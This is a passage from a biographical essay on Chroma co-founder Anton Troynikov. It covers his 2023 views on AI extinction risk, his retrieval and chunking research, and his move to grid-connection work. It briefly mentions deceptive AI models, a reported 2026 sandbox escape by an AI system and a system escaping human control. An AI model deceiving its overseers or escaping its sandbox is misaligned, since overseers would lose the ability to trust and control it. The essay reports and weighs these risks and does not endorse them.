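Troynikov's point is useful in practice, because measures such as watching for new diseases help no matter who is behind an attack. But it isn't reassuring, because it adds a second group of potential culprits without ruling out the first. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, bases his case for concern on the possibility Troynikov raised. He argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is that it would confer power and lower the barriers to dangerous technology. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss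 the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

Human attackers also have weaknesses that software may lack. Most want to survive, and they usually need accomplices, who can back out or reveal the plan. If a fault makes one copy of a model dangerous, every other copy has the same fault.

### What he did fear

Troynikov accepted part of the case that Nielsen would make two years later. He said that some dangerous things remain rare because few people know how to do them, and that a "reasoning machine in your pocket" could change that. He called this a "knowledge capability gap". He had tried to get ChatGPT to explain a classified part of a nuclear weapon, but it refused.

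Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. If 10,000 people have the necessary knowledge, the expected number of such people among them is 0.01. If a chatbot gives that knowledge to 100 million people, the expected number is 100. Troynikov answered that knowledge is not enough, since an attacker still has to act in the physical world. He therefore expected the danger to come from fairly organised groups rather than individuals, though he added that it was "hard to say".

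He also mentioned a study in which researchers reversed the objective of a drug-design program, and it began designing poisons. He found this more concerning than deceptive models. By his own reasoning, it should have worried him a little less than it did, because the program only produced designs and someone would still have had to make the poisons.

His other main fear was propaganda. He thought someone could use even the ChatGPT of early 2023 to write a different message for every voter, or to incite violence. "It's not the AI, it's the people running the AI," he said. He offered no evidence that tailoring a message to one person makes it much more persuasive, and the size of the danger depends on whether it does.

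He placed this fear in a long history of new media upsetting societies until people learned to resist them. His examples included radio, which brought aspiring dictators into every home, and the printing press, which spread Martin Luther's ideas and helped set off the Thirty Years' War. He said the war had halved the population of parts of Europe in a few years. The worst-hit regions did lose about half their people, but over decades. The war also began in 1618, a century after Luther's protest, so the press can be only one cause among many. The web puzzled him more, because people had distrusted it at first and then stopped.

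He concluded from this history that humanity would probably be fine, because the risks of AI "rhyme" with risks it has already survived. That follows only if AI's risks are the ones on his list, such as propaganda, which does have precedents. He had already set aside the risk of a system escaping human control, which would have no close precedent.

He also feared that AI might disappoint. He said excessive hopes had twice led to an "AI winter", first with neural networks and later with expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. He thought another lost decade would be "really bad", and it would also have hurt Chroma, but no such winter has come. He hoped for something like "a PhD in a box", which could turn anyone into a researcher and help people respond to the next pandemic, though he worried about the same reasoning machine in the wrong hands.

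Despite his optimism, Troynikov said no when asked if he would get a brain implant that let him type by thinking. "I've seen how software is written," he said.

### After 2023

There is little evidence about Troynikov's later views, and none that clearly shows he changed his mind. About eight months after the first interview, he returned to Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, for the episode *RAG & Beyond*. Labenz called him a prolific and sometimes provocative commenter who was "still a bit of a doubter" about the reasoning abilities of language models. Troynikov had been testing them on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Doubting that models reason well and believing that engineers can control them are separate reasons not to worry about AI, and later progress has weakened the first more than the second.

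Troynikov became known online for his 2018 Soviet Union thread, but his later posts as @atroyn about AI risk, regulation or open-source models are hard to find and confirm. There is also no dated figure for the account's audience. According to Podchaser, he gave an interview in June 2025 about Chroma, ambitious ideas and political power. Extinction is not mentioned in the description of that interview or of his undated appearance on Members of Technical Staff.

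Many people who build AI have publicly taken the opposing view. In July 2026, after the reported sandbox escape, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Fortune reported that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. Anthropic's head of alignment endorsed his description of what developers believe.

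Their alarm is a reason to take the risk seriously, since they know the systems well, but it doesn't provide the step-by-step account Troynikov asked for. It is unknown whether he would still ask for one. His arguments against AI extinction claims are best read as his views in early 2023, before GPT-4.

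## Retrieval research and the move to electricity, 2023 to 2026

After Chroma's launch, Troynikov worked on a problem with similarity search, which tends to return the nearest document even when it is irrelevant to the question. According to AI Engineer, he gave the example of a question about fish put to a database that holds only documents about birds. The search might still return a document about birds.

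He proposed several remedies. The simplest is for the database to return nothing when the best match scores below a cut-off. Choosing the cut-off is difficult because a score of 0.4 may mean a good match with one embedding model and a poor one with another. Developers can also label every document, in this case by type of animal, and search only those labelled "fish". That search correctly returns nothing, but someone has to label the documents. A database can also give extra weight to passages that share keywords with the question, which lowers the ranking of the penguin passages because they never mention salmon. Finally, a slower model can compare the question with each of the top few dozen passages and re-rank them. This can move a useful passage from tenth place to first, but when every passage is about birds, it only changes their order.

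Troynikov also told developers to test retrieval on their own data, with people judging which results are relevant, instead of relying on an embedding model's score on a public benchmark. In 2023 he taught *Advanced Retrieval for AI with Chroma*, an online course for DeepLearning.AI. *Embedding Adaptor* (Chua, 2024), a free software package, lists the course as a reference.

Troynikov thought AI agents could also use retrieval as memory. An agent would save people's corrections, its own observations and the skills it had learned, and look them up when needed. Voyager, NVIDIA's Minecraft-playing agent, used Chroma for this kind of retrieval. NVIDIA developed Voyager independently, so its use of Chroma is some evidence that the database was useful for more than chatbots.

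By late 2023 Troynikov had added the word "wartime" to his Twitter name. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Chroma now had a clear objective, a cloud service that could spread data over many machines. He also complained that companies were assigning data science teams to improve their retrieval systems, work that he said "is really the responsibility of the product itself". In 2024 he co-wrote two technical reports on improving retrieval.

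### Adjusting the question

Chroma's *Embedding Adapters* (2024), by Suvansh Sanjeev and Troynikov, tests a way to improve search that takes little computation once people have marked which results were useful. Sanjeev and Troynikov changed only the question's embedding, multiplying it by a matrix, a grid of numbers that can rotate and stretch the embedding space. If developers retrained the embedding model instead, they would have to run every document through it again.

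In the earlier example, the question "Can I get my money back?" matched the refund passage, at (0.8, 0.6), better than the delivery passage, at (0.6, 0.8). But suppose most customers who ask this are waiting for a late parcel, and they mark the delivery passage as the useful one. Training might produce a matrix that moves the question from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The scores become:

delivery: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

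refunds: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

Delivery now ranks first. Stable Attribution had also stretched a latent space before measuring distances, but it had no labelled answers from which to work out the direction.

On a benchmark drawn from an English-language forum, the matrix improved the ranking of results by up to 70% and did better than retraining the embedding model. As few as 1,500 labelled pairs of questions and documents were enough to train a matrix. The method also improved an English-trained model's searches in Spanish and Korean, though the Korean results remained poor.

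The 70% figure probably overstates the benefit. Each embedding had 384 numbers, so the matrix had 147,456 (384 × 384) adjustable entries, enough to memorise the quirks of 1,500 pairs. When Sanjeev and Troynikov trained the matrix on some questions and tested it on others, the gains were "more modest". Developers should expect gains closer to these, because their users will keep asking new questions.

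### Where to cut a document

Troynikov wrote the other report with Brandon Smith, and Chroma published it in July 2024. It is about chunking, which means cutting documents into passages before embedding them. A passage that covers three topics gets one embedding that represents none of them well. A very short passage may lose its context. For example, "It fell by 12%" is little use without the sentence before it.

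Smith and Troynikov compared ways of cutting text using a State of the Union address, Wikipedia articles, chat logs, financial reports and biomedical papers, about 328,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total. GPT-4 wrote factual questions about the texts and quoted the excerpts that answered them. Chroma notes that GPT-4 kept joining two questions with "and" until the researchers made it include an oath not to. Smith and Troynikov rejected questions whose quotations did not match the text exactly, and used embeddings to remove near-duplicates and irrelevant excerpts, which left 472 questions.

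They measured recall, the share of the relevant tokens that the search retrieves, and precision, the share of the retrieved tokens that are relevant. Suppose the answer takes up 50 tokens, and the search returns five 200-token chunks that together contain 40 of them. Recall is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, and precision is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. They also divided the number of relevant tokens retrieved by the number of tokens that were relevant, retrieved or both. In this example, the result is 40 ÷ 1,010, almost the same as precision. The two measures were also almost the same in their results.

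These were some of the averages when the search returned five chunks:

| How the text is cut | Maximum chunk (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed length | 800 | 400 | 87.9% | 1.4% |
| At paragraph and sentence breaks | 200 | 0 | 88.1% | 7.0% |
| Where the embeddings change sharply | None | 0 | 83.6% | 1.5% |
| By grouping similar 50-token pieces | 400 | 0 | 91.3% | 4.5% |
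| By grouping similar 50-token pieces | 200 | 0 | 87.3% | 8.0% |
| Where GPT-4o chooses | None | 0 | 91.9% | 3.9% |

The grouping method and the GPT-4o method were their own. The sizes in the top row were OpenAI's defaults for its Assistants product at the time.

The differences in recall are fairly small. Recall varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so an average over 472 questions is uncertain by about 1.4 points. The difference between 87.9% and 88.1% is therefore too small to be meaningful, and GPT-4o's lead over simple cutting at sentence breaks is only modest evidence that it is better. GPT-4o's method could also take tens of minutes to run. Precision varied much more. Cutting at paragraph and sentence breaks gave five times the precision of OpenAI's chunk sizes, with the same recall and almost no extra work, which is probably the most useful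 result for a developer.

The best settings also depended on the embedding model. With a smaller model, overlapping the fixed-length chunks raised recall from 77.1% to 82.4%. Troynikov's main advice in a session about this research was "Always, always, always look at your data," according to the host's notes in jxnl.co's *Text Chunking* (2025).

The test was easier than real use in two ways. The embedding filter removed questions that looked unlike their answers, which are the hardest to search for. Every question also had an answer somewhere in the texts, so the test could not measure whether a system would correctly return nothing, as in the problem of the fish and the birds.

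In his 2023 talk at the AI Engineer Summit, Troynikov discussed detecting changes of topic by finding where a language model predicts the next word poorly. Smith and Troynikov later tried this and reported that it failed because the model adjusted to each new topic too quickly to give a clear signal.

Later studies complicated the emphasis on recall. In a FloTorch test of whether a language model answered correctly, described on Prem AI's company blog, chunking by meaning scored only 54%. The blog attributes this to fragments averaging 43 tokens, too short to answer from. In July 2025 Chroma published *Context Rot*, a study of 18 language models whose performance became inconsistent as the input grew longer, even when the task was no harder. Surplus text can therefore do more harm than Troynikov had allowed for when, according to jxnl.co, he considered recall the most important measure because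 models were getting better at ignoring irrelevant text.

### Language models and the early web

In July 2024 Troynikov told Software Engineering Daily that people should treat a language model as a "general-purpose information processing system" and explore what it could do. He compared AI to the early web, which businesses saw as a new way to publish, so they put their menus and catalogues online. Likewise, most people first met AI as a chatbot, so they built chatbots. Chatbots that answered questions about a user's documents were still the most popular use of Chroma, and he called them "the GeoCities website of AI", after the 1990s service for home-made web pages.

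Troynikov's main message was that ordinary software engineers could now work with AI. They no longer needed a PhD or a cluster of computers, since they could send text to somebody else's model over the internet and get text back. He thought $10 would pay for plenty of experiments. They did need to understand that the model predicts text and keeps nothing between requests, so their program must send the whole conversation each time. He also advised them not to think of the model as someone they were talking to, and said he had to remind himself of this.

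He expected AI to be most useful for office chores such as reconciling invoices in different formats, and called this one of the more boring opinions in San Francisco. Automating one chore might not be worth the trouble, but a large organisation has dozens or hundreds of them.

Troynikov warned against letting a model produce a large amount of work and having a person check it all at the end, because people are bad at constant vigilance. He preferred that people correct the model as it worked and that the system save their corrections for next time. This is sensible, but it weakens his 2023 argument that a deceptive model matters little if people can measure whether it has done the job.

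He also wanted models to detect when they lacked information and retrieve it. He said that in most systems the model had no information about where its documents came from, and the database had no indication that a model was querying it. He expected early prototypes connecting the two to appear within six months.

### Leaving Chroma for the power grid

The date Troynikov left day-to-day work at Chroma is not public. He still spoke as one of its founders in July 2024. By 13 November 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation was describing his latest work as "powering hyperscale AI compute for America". He probably left between those dates, though he may have done both jobs for a time.

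According to AI Engineer, Troynikov is now co-founder and chief executive of American Terawatt, which develops high-voltage direct current (HVDC) transmission for large industrial users, including AI data centres. Innolope's *American Terawatt, Inc* summarises a notice that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 27 May 2026. According to the notice, the company had raised $52,564,341 from private investors. The notice lists Troynikov, Arani Bhattacharyay and Robert Parker as executive officers and directors.

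In its sponsor entry on an events site, Infocast's *American Terawatt*, the company offers to cut the typical time for a grid connection "from years to months". The entry mentions high-capacity transformers, automated controls and early work on permits, but not direct current, and it names no customer or site. The company's fundraising is well documented, but there is no confirmed project to show that it can deliver a connection in months.

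### Why a connection takes years

American Terawatt wants to solve a real problem, the delay in connecting large projects to the grid. Before a grid operator connects one, it simulates the grid at peak demand to see whether any equipment would overload. If so, the utility has to price and build upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the queue for these studies, which is first come, first served and almost free to join. Developers submit speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places, and have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. When one drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects behind it. In an extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

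The best figures on waiting times are for power plants, whose median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centres go through a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, developers were requesting 143.5 gigawatts for data centres on the main Texas grid, about 1.7 times the grid's record demand. They will probably never build many of these data centres, but the requests still hold up the queue.

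IFP's *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026) points out that reforms in 2023 covered power plants but not large electricity users. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider new rules for users above 20 megawatts. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* asks whether users who agree to cut their demand when necessary should get faster grid-connection studies, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large users should pay the full cost of upgrades.

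*American Gigawatts* (2025), a Foundation for American Innovation position paper on the same problem, attributes it to misaligned incentives between grid operators and data-centre developers. Troynikov may have contributed, since the paper has the same date as his profile at the foundation, but the foundation's summary does not name the authors.

### What direct current changes

Most power lines carry alternating current, which keeps reversing direction. A high-voltage direct current (HVDC) line carries current in one direction only, so it needs equipment at each end to convert between the two. *High Voltage Direct Current* (2024), a fact sheet from the large American grid operator PJM, says HVDC can move large amounts of power over very long distances and connect grids that run at different frequencies. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advances in High-Voltage Direct Current (HVDC)* reports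 that the United States has only about 2,370 miles of HVDC lines, or 0.4% of its transmission lines.

A simplified calculation shows why distance matters. Power is voltage times current, and a line loses power as heat at a rate equal to the current squared times the resistance. Suppose a line with a resistance of 10 ohms has to carry 1,000 megawatts. At a steady 500,000 volts, the current is 2,000 amps:

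loss = 2,000² × 10 = 40,000,000 watts, or 40 megawatts

At half the voltage, the current would double and the loss would rise to 160 megawatts. All long-distance lines therefore use high voltages, whether they carry alternating or direct current.

Direct current has an advantage because its voltage stays at the maximum. Alternating voltage rises and falls, so a peak of 500,000 volts is only as effective as a steady 354,000. An alternating-current line then needs about 2,830 amps to carry the same power, and it loses 80 megawatts. The direct-current line loses 40 megawatts in the wires. If its converters waste another 15, its total loss is 55 megawatts, still 25 less than with alternating current. On a line a tenth as long, direct current would lose 19 megawatts, 4 in the wires and 15 in the converters, against 8 for alternating current.

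HVDC could help with the queue for studies because its operators can set how much power flows through the line, which makes its effect on the surrounding grid easier to predict. Its lower losses don't shorten the queue. A new line also still needs a route, permits and a lot of money. Energy Central describes a 339-mile HVDC line that cost $6 billion and took from 2022 to January 2026 to build. At that price per mile, all the money in American Terawatt's filing would pay for about three miles. An overhead line could be much cheaper, and customers might pay for construction, but the company will need far more than it has reported raising to build long lines itself.

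### Chroma under Huber

Jeff Huber remains Chroma's chief executive. The company now sells Chroma Cloud, the kind of hosted service Troynikov was planning in late 2023. Its database combines vector search with keyword search and filtering, two of his remedies for irrelevant results. Another product, Chroma Sync, splits, embeds and indexes web pages and code, so customers can leave more of that work to Chroma, as he had wanted.

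In March 2026 Chroma published its report on Context-1, a model built for searching. The model splits a question into smaller ones, searches repeatedly and discards irrelevant results, then passes the remaining documents to a separate model that writes the answer. Context-1 partly provides the closer link between models and databases that Troynikov had hoped for in 2024.

Chroma said in 2026 that more than 90,000 open-source codebases on GitHub used its software, according to AI Engineer. That is a sign of wide adoption, but it doesn't measure how many developers pay for the cloud service. Chroma's documentation still directs developers to the chunking report that Troynikov wrote with Smith.
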